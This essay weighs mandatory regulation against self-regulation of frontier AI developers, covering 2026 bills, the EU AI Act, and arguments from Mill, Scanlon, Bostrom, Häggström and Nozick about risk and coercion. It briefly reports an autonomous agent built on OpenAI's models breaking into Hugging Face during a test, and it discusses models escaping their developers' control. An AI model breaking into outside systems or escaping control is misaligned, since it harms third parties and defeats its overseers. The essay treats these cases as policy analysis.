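# Mandatory safety regulation of AI developers: the justifications and the case for self-regulation

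## What mandatory safety rules and self-regulation are

Mandatory safety regulation of AI developers legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI systems to take safety precautions, and penalizes those that don't. The main alternative is self-regulation, in which the companies write their own safety rules, monitor themselves and decide what to do about a breach. There are only a few such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and plan on almost any subject, unlike older systems that did one job.

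The dispute intensified in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in a breach that began in one of OpenAI's own tests. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, but President Donald Trump dismissed the idea, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" instead.

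Mandatory rules are a form of coercion, because a company that ignores one is fined and, if it persists, may face a court order. The liberal tradition in political thought holds, broadly, that whoever coerces must justify it. The justification is easy to find when a company has injured someone, but AI safety laws mostly concern harm that has not happened yet. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observed in November that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, which is the scale of harm the rules are meant to prevent. Hugging Face suffered a real injury, but a small one by that measure, and a statute binds every developer above some size, including those whose systems have caused no harm. On the liberal view, the state therefore needs some other reason to compel these companies.

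Lawyers call a duty that applies before any harm an ex ante rule, and a duty to pay compensation afterwards ex post liability. States often impose ex ante rules. For example, a driver with a spotless record still needs a licence. People tolerate these familiar rules, but that doesn't show that the rules are justified, or that whatever justifies them for cars also applies to AI models.

### From a company's own policy to a licence

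Regulation and self-regulation are the ends of a scale, and much of the argument about AI concerns points in between. Arrangements along the scale differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and whether a company can withdraw.

The loosest form of self-regulation is a company's own policy. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It is a safety framework, a published document that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what the developer does when it finds them. Anthropic wrote the policy, judges its own compliance with it and can rewrite it.

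Companies can also make joint commitments through an industry standard or pact. This gives each company some assurance about how its rivals will behave, though one that breaks its word risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. The current American example is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal and external safety auditors that the heads of six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

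Supervised self-regulation is further along the scale. An industry body writes the rules, every company in the trade must belong to it, and a public agency can overrule its decisions. American securities brokers work under such a body, but AI developers don't yet have one. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which each large developer would write its own plan for managing severe risks, and private assessors licensed by the government would review it. That would put private bodies under public control, but the industry wouldn't write common rules for its members. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception". Securities brokers are a partial counterexample,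 since their industry body polices them under a federal agency's supervision. Her claim doesn't account for arrangements like this in the middle of the scale.

A legislature imposes a statutory duty, and a company cannot opt out of it while it stays in the business. The best-known example in AI is California's SB 53. It requires companies to publish documents on how they follow best practice (TechBriefly, 2025), so much of the content of the rules still comes from the companies.

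Licensing is the strictest form of mandatory rule because a company needs official approval before it can release a model, whereas under an ordinary duty it may release one unless it has broken a rule. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A licence can also apply to the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that any AI company worth $1 billion or more obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. Her conditions include a union representative on the board and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A danger to the public might justify a licence, but it would justify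 only the conditions that reduce that danger, so requiring a union representative needs a separate argument.

Some designs fall between a duty and a licence. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

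It can be hard to tell from official documents where a company really falls on the scale. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute anyway. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and Hashim and colleagues likewise think that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders can't easily judge this because, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October, the administration had not published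 the framework, and even the list of models it covers was unclear.

The legal test seems better for sorting the arguments. Under this test, a rule is mandatory if the law sets or backs it and penalizes breaches, whether or not the developer agreed to it. The framework is therefore voluntary. But if the critics are right about how it works in practice, it is also the hardest kind of coercion to assess, because outsiders cannot inspect the terms or the reasons for them.

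### What the rules require, and against which dangers

Legislators can't directly observe how dangerous a company's AI is, so they use proxies to decide which companies to regulate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a measure of computing effort) and places heavier duties on developers that spent more on AI over the previous 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead sponsors. The AI Kill Switch Act sets two financial thresholds. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year.

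The choice of proxy affects which incidents a rule covers. Read literally, the Kill Switch bill would not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

The many bills impose fairly similar duties. A developer typically has to publish a safety framework, test its models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to an agency within a fixed time (15 days under the Kill Switch Act) and let outsiders audit its work. Many proposals also protect whistleblowers. The drafts differ more on the power to block a release or shut a system down. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development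 in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. The government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

These designs differ largely in who loses when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft the government must persuade a judge, which makes release more likely when safety is uncertain, whereas a licence makes delay more likely because the developer must satisfy an official. The duties also burden companies to very different degrees. Publishing a document takes staff time, while a blocked release can make a developer lose its place in the market, so a reason strong enough to justify required publication may be far too weak to justify blocking a release. It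 is therefore hard to evaluate an argument for or against "regulation" in general without knowing which duty it concerns.

The bills mostly address two dangers. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to make a weapon or attack computer systems. The other is loss of control, where a model does something its developer did not intend and cannot stop. Anthropic's draft confines the blocking power to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developer's control, and the American AI Security Act adds chemical and radiological weapons. The draft SAFE AI Act also covers a possible cause of lost control, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Under that draft, Hashim and colleagues report, a federal testing centre could require developers to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level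 of human oversight. The two dangers call for somewhat different arguments. In a case of misuse, the developer can argue, as a maker of kitchen knives would, that the wrongdoer is responsible for the harm, but when a model escapes control there may be no wrongdoer to blame.

### The law in December 2026

Some of these rules are law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires prominent AI companies to publish safety documents and gives them a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Illinois has SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists all three states as having frontier safety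 laws.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. It has proposals, of which four matter most:

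| Proposal | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and outside review, without binding federal safety standards | In a House committee since July; Trahan has revised it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not joined the new version |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, power to block a release | Bipartisan discussion draft |
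| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to keep a means of shutdown; fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bipartisan bill, in a House committee since July |

A recurring dispute is whether federal law should override state law, which is called pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year came from the executive branch, and that none was a statute.

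Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is a comfortable majority but short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. If passed, most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

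### Whom a rule protects

An AI system can harm three groups of people. Developers, including their owners, employees and investors, have chosen to take part in building it. Customers have chosen to use it and get something in exchange. Everyone else is a third party, who has no role in the company and no dealings with it but can still be harmed. Hugging Face was a third party in the July breach. It had no part in the bargain between OpenAI and its customers, but OpenAI's test still reached it.

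The distinction matters because of paternalism, which is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. Suppose a design studio buys an AI agent to manage its files. The seller warns that the agent sometimes deletes things it shouldn't, and the studio's owner accepts the risk in return for a lower price. If only the studio can lose by the sale, a law forbidding it overrides an informed decision by both sides to protect an owner who doesn't want the protection. Libertarians object to such laws, and so do many liberals who follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that the state may restrain people only to prevent harm to others.

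If the agent has access to the internet and, once in several thousand jobs, breaks into a stranger's server, the harm falls on an owner who signed nothing and got no discount. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality. A rule against the sale would now restrict the studio and the seller to protect someone else, which isn't paternalism on any usual definition. The rule may still be a bad one if, say, it is too expensive or the risk is negligible. But the objection that people should decide for themselves no longer counts against it, and if anything supports it, because the server's owner had no say in the sale.

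Customers can't knowingly accept a risk that the developer has kept from them. A duty to publish test results is therefore mostly not paternalistic, because it informs customers and leaves the choice to them. Children are a separate case, because few people think a twelve-year-old's consent carries much weight.

The labels also depend on the risk, so the same person can accept one risk and be a third party to another. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot accepts that it may give a wrong answer about a recipe. She has not thereby accepted that a stranger might use the same model to make a pathogen, so she is a third party to that risk. The same goes for the developer's own staff. They may have accepted much more risk than their neighbours have, but they can hardly have accepted it on their neighbours' behalf.

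The same rule often protects both customers and bystanders, as a test before release does, so a critic may suspect that talk of bystanders is cover for protecting customers against their will. One way to check is to ask whether the rule would still have a purpose if the customers' own safety didn't count. A ban on risky file-managing agents with no access to anything outside the studio would have none. Rules against engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and models that escape control would still have one, because those harms would reach people whether or not they had bought anything from the developer. The SAFE AI draft makes this distinction in a liability clause that holds developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

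## Whether the public's interests can justify a rule

The simplest case for binding a developer that has injured nobody appeals to the interests of third parties. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The choices of frontier developers put third parties at risk of serious harm.
2. The developers would bear only a small part of the cost of that harm.
3. Preventing serious harm to others is a proper ground for coercion.
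4. The state may therefore impose safety duties on the developers.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defends both factual premises. It argues that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety, and that frontier systems impose costs on outsiders, some possibly larger than a developer could repay. It adds that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that will probably transform society. This last reason is about who should decide, and it would hold even if the technology were perfectly safe, so it doesn't support an argument from harm.

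Schuett and colleagues had only modest evidence of danger in 2024. Criminals could already use AI systems to write personalized phishing messages, but recent assessments had found that existing systems did not meaningfully raise the risk of biological attack. They expected later systems to be more dangerous, and conceded that the most serious scenarios, such as agents that copy themselves and evade control, were more speculative. The Hugging Face breach two years later showed that a developer's mistake can affect people outside the company, though it killed no one. The first premise therefore depends on a probability that nobody can yet measure well.

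Even in a catastrophe that killed everyone, including the developers, their share of the loss would be tiny compared with their share of the gain from a successful release, so their own risk of death is a weak objection to the second premise. If a company's owners and staff numbered 100,000, they would make up one in 80,000 of the dead but would receive most of the profit from a success. A chief executive who wants to live has a reason to be careful, but that reason covers only their own life and perhaps their family's, while the risk falls on eight billion people.

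The third premise comes from the harm principle, which Mill defended in *On Liberty* (1859) and which holds that only preventing harm to others can justify coercion. He meant it to cover risk as well as injury, since he thought that conduct creating a definite risk of damage to others isn't a protected liberty. He also warned that harm to others doesn't always justify interference, because people often cause others loss while pursuing legitimate aims.

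The premises show that a safety duty might justifiably be enforced by law, but not quite that it should be. Supporters still have to show that the duty would prevent enough harm to justify the burdens it places on everybody, and that less coercive measures wouldn't work as well. Most of the serious disagreement is about these two claims.

### Which interests count

An interest is anything that makes a person's life go better or worse. A right is stronger because it puts someone else under a duty. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person has a right when one of their interests is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. A baker has an interest in keeping her customers, but they have no duty to keep buying her bread. She also has an interest in staying alive, and everyone has a duty not to poison her.

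An argument from interests is easier to accept than one from rights, because its defenders don't have to show that a small risk violates anybody's rights. But they do have to weigh the interests on the other side, including the developer's profits and the benefits to its customers. They also need a way to exclude interests that clearly can't justify coercion, since almost anything a large company does makes somebody worse off.

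The same AI company might affect three people in different ways. A nurse catches a pathogen that the company's model helped a stranger make. A translator loses her clients because the company's service is cheaper and better. A priest is disgusted to learn that people are using its chatbot to write sermons.

The nurse has the clearest complaint. Her health matters to her whatever else she wants from life, and she could have done little to avoid the infection. A rule requiring developers to test models for knowledge of pathogens before release would also make infections like hers less likely.

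The translator may suffer more than someone who catches a mild illness, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish her case from the nurse's. Her loss also counts as an externality, but economists distinguish losses that work through prices from losses like pollution. When a cheaper service takes the translator's clients, the clients keep the money they used to pay her, whereas the nurse's fever benefits nobody. Mill reached a similar result. He observed that whoever wins a competition profits from someone else's disappointment, and he denied that the losers have a claim to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If they had one, nobody could open a shop next to another shop. The translator may deserve retraining or unemployment pay, and a legislature may have reasons to slow mass job losses, but those are matters for labour policy, since requiring the company to test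 for pathogens would not bring her clients back.

The priest's distress is real too, but it depends on his belief about how other people ought to behave. If such distress justified coercion, a majority could ban any practice it found repugnant, including the priest's own religion. But some cases that look like mere offence also involve injury. A fake pornographic image of a real woman, which Schuett and colleagues list among existing risks, offends many people who see it, but the better reason to forbid it is that it injures her.

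The harm principle therefore supports safety rules that protect life, health, property and similar interests against dangers people can't easily avoid, such as engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and escaped models.

### A tiny risk to everyone

These dangers are mostly possible rather than actual, and the chance of the worst ones may be very low. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, works out what a low chance amounts to. Suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

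8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

But each person's risk is one in a million, roughly the risk of dying on a drive of a few hundred miles. The release could be a grave wrong or a trivial one, depending on how risks to different people combine.

Utilitarians and cost-benefit analysts add up each person's interests. American agencies value reductions in risk at $10 million or somewhat more per life saved, which comes to about $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death. By this reckoning, removing that chance for each of eight billion people is worth about $80 billion, so a test that did so would be worth requiring even if it cost the developer $1 billion.

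Häggström would give the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he won't declare the release wrong on that ground alone. The calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on whether the result of such a multiplication should guide action. If the disaster is large enough, the same method lets even a minute chance of it outweigh everything else.

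Other philosophers reject adding up people's interests at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defended a form of contractualism, which grounds morality in what people could justify to one another. He argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in agony at a television station, whom the staff can free only by interrupting a World Cup match. Almost everyone thinks they should free him, however many viewers would miss part of the game.

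Contractualists disagree about how to extend this to risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante version, in which people compare their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and each discounts the possible harm by its probability. Each person's complaint against Häggström's release is then based on a one-in-a-million chance of death, and it is no stronger because billions of others have the same complaint. If the mandatory test would cost one of the company's founders $1 million, his complaint may be larger than any other single person's, even if he is so rich that he would hardly notice the loss. His complaint could then be enough to reject the rule, even though the test would provide $80 billion of risk reduction. Frick allows that complaints like these are not the whole of morality, so the number of lives at stake can still matter.

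Scanlon's original version was ex post, meaning that people compare the burdens they would actually end up bearing. If a factory's fumes gave each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die, and each would have a complaint of the strongest kind. The AI release has the same expected death toll, but there is a 99.9999 per cent chance that nobody dies and nobody has a complaint. An ex post contractualist has firm grounds to forbid the fumes, but for the AI release must decide how much weight to give a complaint that probably no one will ever have. Giving it full weight would rule out most ordinary activity, since any flight or building site might kill somebody. Discounting it by its probability would make it as tiny as the complaint on Frick's version.

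Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds both versions inadequate and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Under that proposal, eight billion people could object to living under a threat even if it never came true. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk, not by anyone's uncertainty about it. The distinction matters for AI because much of the uncertainty about a finished model is ignorance. Its training may already have largely settled whether it will try to escape. If so, the objective risk could be close to zero or far above one in a million, and a developer's low estimate wouldn't show that people's complaints are weak.

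The dispute over adding people's complaints together matters less as the risk grows. Häggström judges the current risk of extinction to be in double-digit percentages, and at 10 per cent each person has a serious complaint on their own. He also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue at a risk of up to 2 per cent, which is 20,000 times Häggström's one in a million. Risks also accumulate across releases. Häggström points out that if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases, or 35 if the risks are independent. But 35 releases at one in a million each would still carry a tiny total risk. For risks that small, a supporter of mandatory rules does need to add complaints across people and defend doing so.

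### The people who lose by delay

The best reply for opponents of regulation is that third parties also stand to gain from AI. A cancer patient who has never dealt with a developer may survive only if its model helps to find a drug. If a rule delays the model and she dies waiting, her loss is as great as any the rule prevents.

Bostrom (2026) takes this reply furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, here considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient whose condition will otherwise kill him, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

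His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The larger figure is how long people would live on average if they always died at the rate of healthy twenty-year-olds. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 per cent. The result leans heavily on the 1,400. If success brought only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

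Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research continues. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that had an 80 per cent chance of success, which is a loss of about two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is about eight months.

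Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths are few compared with these figures. About that many people ordinarily die every 70 minutes. If a test removed a one-in-a-million risk but postponed the end of ageing and disease by a single day, the delay would lead to about twenty times as many deaths as the test prevented. Anyone who justifies a safety rule by counting the lives it would save must also count the deaths caused by delay.

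The calculation can favour a delay when the risk is larger. If each day of the American AI Security Act's 30-day review postponed the end of all ordinary deaths by a day, 5.1 million people, or about 0.06 per cent of humanity, would die in the meantime. The review would still save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of universal death by more than about six in ten thousand. Most reviews would lead to far fewer deaths, because few releases lead straight to a cure for ageing and researchers can usually keep working while officials examine a model.

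Bostrom's conclusions leave more room for regulation than his surgery comparison suggests. He favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a model in which the decision-maker can test the system before deciding whether to launch or wait. In that model, testing improves the expected outcome whether it shortens or lengthens the wait. But Bostrom doubts that officials could specify sensible safety standards precisely enough, and he warns that a badly designed pause could replace real safety work with box-ticking or shift development towards less scrupulous actors. He denies that his analysis supports any particular policy.

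Much of the criticism of Bostrom's models concerns what they leave out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years misses things people want, such as happy lives for their children, and that Bostrom's comparison gives a planner a decision that belongs to the patient. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

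Small changes to the model's assumptions can change its results a great deal. Another commenter re-ran it assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and the best delay in the 20 per cent case rose from eight months to 11 years. Someone else pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatments, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

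A different objection is that delay doesn't harm the cancer patient. One participant in the discussion argued that the disease kills her, and that a postponed cure is a benefit she misses. After all, nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before he would have found the cure. Another participant replied that regulation is more like stopping a surgeon from operating by holding a gun to his head, which harms the patient.

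The surgeon example defeats the simple version of the objection, because a state that stops a willing rescuer does more than fail to help. But this surgeon endangers no one else. If his operation might release a lethal gas into the rest of the hospital, stopping him until someone had checked the valves would still be bad for his patient, but it's hard to see how it would wrong her, since she has no claim to a rescue that endangers other patients. Mill similarly thought that society should ordinarily make people answer for the harm they do, and only exceptionally for the harm they fail to prevent. A developer does harm by releasing a dangerous model, but only fails to help by holding back a useful one.

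This makes the harm from delay count for less, but it still counts. In the hospital, the patient and the people at risk are different, whereas with AI the same person often hopes for the cure and fears the catastrophe. Her choice is closer to Bostrom's operation. Bostrom expects the old and the ill to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. An 80-year-old with heart failure may reasonably want superintelligence tomorrow, while a healthy 20-year-old may reasonably want to wait for decades. The public therefore has no single interest in the timing of superintelligence that a rule could serve.

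### Foreigners and people not yet born

Most of the people an American developer might endanger live abroad. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so more than 7,600 of the 8,000 expected deaths would be of foreigners. If American law may count only American interests, only around 340 of those deaths count.

The harm principle gives little support for that discount. Death harms a Kenyan as much as a Texan, and the state needs no authority over the Kenyan to restrain a company inside its own borders. Governments already accept this for other dangers. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in Washington State, and an arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state has the right to permit such serious injury to its neighbour. Bostrom remarked in the discussion of his paper that voters and governments care relatively little about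 people in other countries. Their spending supports his claim, but declining to send money abroad is different from letting a company poison people there. Counting foreigners doesn't always favour regulation, though, because they would also share in the cures and so would be harmed by delay.

Some future people will be born whatever a developer does, and a safety rule can protect them just as it protects people alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It is no excuse that the child didn't exist at the time. Similarly, a pathogen that escaped in 2027 and kept circulating could harm people born in 2040.

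Extinction is harder to fit under Mill's principle, because the people it prevents from existing never suffer harm. Some philosophers count them anyway. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of extinction into ten billion expected deaths. But this argument concerns how much value the future could hold, while Mill's principle concerns harm to particular people. It also worsens the problem with tiny probabilities. Häggström has come to see the argument as an impractical detour, since the same catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

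Future generations can still count indirectly, because living people care about what comes after them. Many want grandchildren, or want their language or city to outlast them, and extinction would frustrate those wishes. Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about how strong such wishes are. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Another pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms. The stakes for the eight billion people now alive are enough to justify a duty to test models, whatever the strength of these wishes. The case for delaying a decade may well depend on their strength, given how far a modest concern for posterity moved the best launch date.

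### Who may speak for the public

Knowing what is good for the public doesn't settle who may act on it. A developer can cite the public's interest as readily as a regulator can, and could use Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day to support its case. A vigilante who cut the power to a data centre could also claim to act in the public's interest. The premise that preventing harm can justify coercion isn't limited to coercion by the state, yet most people who accept it would still want the police to arrest the vigilante.

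One reason to prefer the state is that it can bind every developer by the same published rule, and a developer that thinks the rule unlawful can go to court. This supports having a common authority, but it doesn't show which body deserves the role. An election might settle that, although it would confer authority through citizens' consent rather than their interests. American elections would also leave out the 96 per cent of humanity that lives outside the United States.

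Kulveit's complaint about a planner who decides for the patient also applies to regulators. An official who blocks a launch because people really want safety is guessing at their wishes, just like an enthusiast who launches because people really want to live to 1,000. The guess is safest where nearly everyone agrees. Hardly anybody, old or young, wants a stranger to get help making a pathogen, so a duty to test whether a model gives such help requires little guesswork. Regulators would find it much harder to justify deciding how many more years of ordinary disease and ageing to accept for a lower risk of extinction. That decision favours either the 80-year-old or the 20-year-old, and regulators can't settle which it should favour by appealing to the public's interests.

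## The libertarian argument that imposed risk violates rights

Libertarians mostly refuse to weigh people's interests against each other in this way. They hold that people own themselves and their property, and that nobody, including a government, may use force against someone who hasn't used force or fraud or taken what isn't theirs. A developer could therefore make millions of people worse off, for example by putting them out of work, without doing anything that others may forcibly stop. To justify safety rules, a libertarian has to show that merely putting someone at risk can violate their rights.

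The best-known libertarian discussion of risk is by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that any right a state has to coerce comes from moral prohibitions that individuals could enforce without it. He concluded that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Such a state may not make some citizens help others or forbid people to do things for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only respect for negative rights, which are rights against interference.

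### Why some risks are permissible and others aren't

Nozick described a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross only with consent. He then asked why the law should ever forbid a crossing if the victim gets full compensation. One reason is that offenders who aren't caught pay nothing, so a duty to pay may not deter them. Another is that compensation divides the gains unfairly. If a company would pay up to $100 to do something to you, and you would accept $20, any price in between leaves you both better off. But if the company may act first and compensate you later, you get $20 and it keeps the other $80.

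The reason that interested Nozick most for banning assault, rather than allowing it with compensation, was fear. If a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, the money might fully cover the injury, but you would still spend the month afraid. So would everyone else who knew that the law allowed such attacks, and most of them would receive no money because nobody would ever attack them. Nozick thought that this gives the public a legitimate interest in banning assault. He added that an act must cross someone's boundary before the question of banning it arises, so a panic about a harmless technology wouldn't justify a ban.

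Nozick also asked why the law shouldn't forbid every boundary crossing to which the victim hasn't agreed in advance. Sometimes getting that agreement is impossible. A pilot can't ask everyone under the flight path, and doesn't know whose roof the plane might hit. If the law punished every accidental crossing, even well-meaning people could never be sure of avoiding punishment. Nozick therefore allowed some crossings in return for compensation, mainly where prior agreement would be impossible or very costly and the act doesn't spread fear. He admitted that he had no precise rule for the cases in between.

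Nozick had more trouble with risks, because almost any act has some chance of crossing a boundary. He considered a rule that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to them (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) reaches a fixed threshold. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is valued at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent. A penny threshold would then forbid imposing that risk on anyone, which could outlaw a good deal of ordinary driving. Nozick found it hard to imagine any principled place to set the threshold.

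The law could forbid a risky act, allow it if whoever does it compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if they compensate everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not harm follows. Nozick thought that compensating everyone exposed seemed fairest in some cases but would be enormously cumbersome. He suggested that it might still be the best option left for deadly risks, because the dead can't be compensated.

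He also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. This works fairly well for driving, since most of the people a car might hit also drive. Frontier AI fits the proposal badly because a nurse in Nairobi, for example, gains no comparable right to endanger Google's shareholders. She may get a useful chatbot, but that is a different benefit from the one Fried described, and nobody has asked her to accept the risk in exchange for it.

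### Whether a restricted developer is owed anything

Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop for the disadvantages the ban causes. His example was an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anybody. Forbidding him to drive makes other people safer, but in a society built around cars it leaves him with the cost of taxis or a chauffeur.

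Nozick didn't think everyone who loses money because of a ban is owed compensation. If residents near a factory stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process, he wrote, they surely don't have to pay for the manufacturer's lost profit. Nozick compared the restricted person's position with the normal situation, not with how well that person would have done without the ban. Someone who can't drive is at a disadvantage because nearly everybody drives, but a manufacturer who can still make a profit with his second-best process is not at a disadvantage.

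A frontier developer resembles the manufacturer much more than the driver. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, and a company that can't release its newest model can still sell its older ones. On Nozick's view, the public would therefore owe the company nothing for profit lost to a safety test or a delayed release. He also thought that people who merely refrain from endangering their neighbours can't charge the market price for doing so, since the neighbours would be just as safe if those people didn't exist.

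The developer might answer that it only wants to release software, as thousands of companies do every day. Nozick saw this weakness in his principle, since playing Russian roulette on a stranger could likewise be described as an unusually dangerous way of having fun. He fell back on asking whether the ban takes away someone's only way of earning a living, and the staff of a frontier developer could easily find other work. Patients might have a stronger claim if a rule cut them off from a treatment they already depended on.

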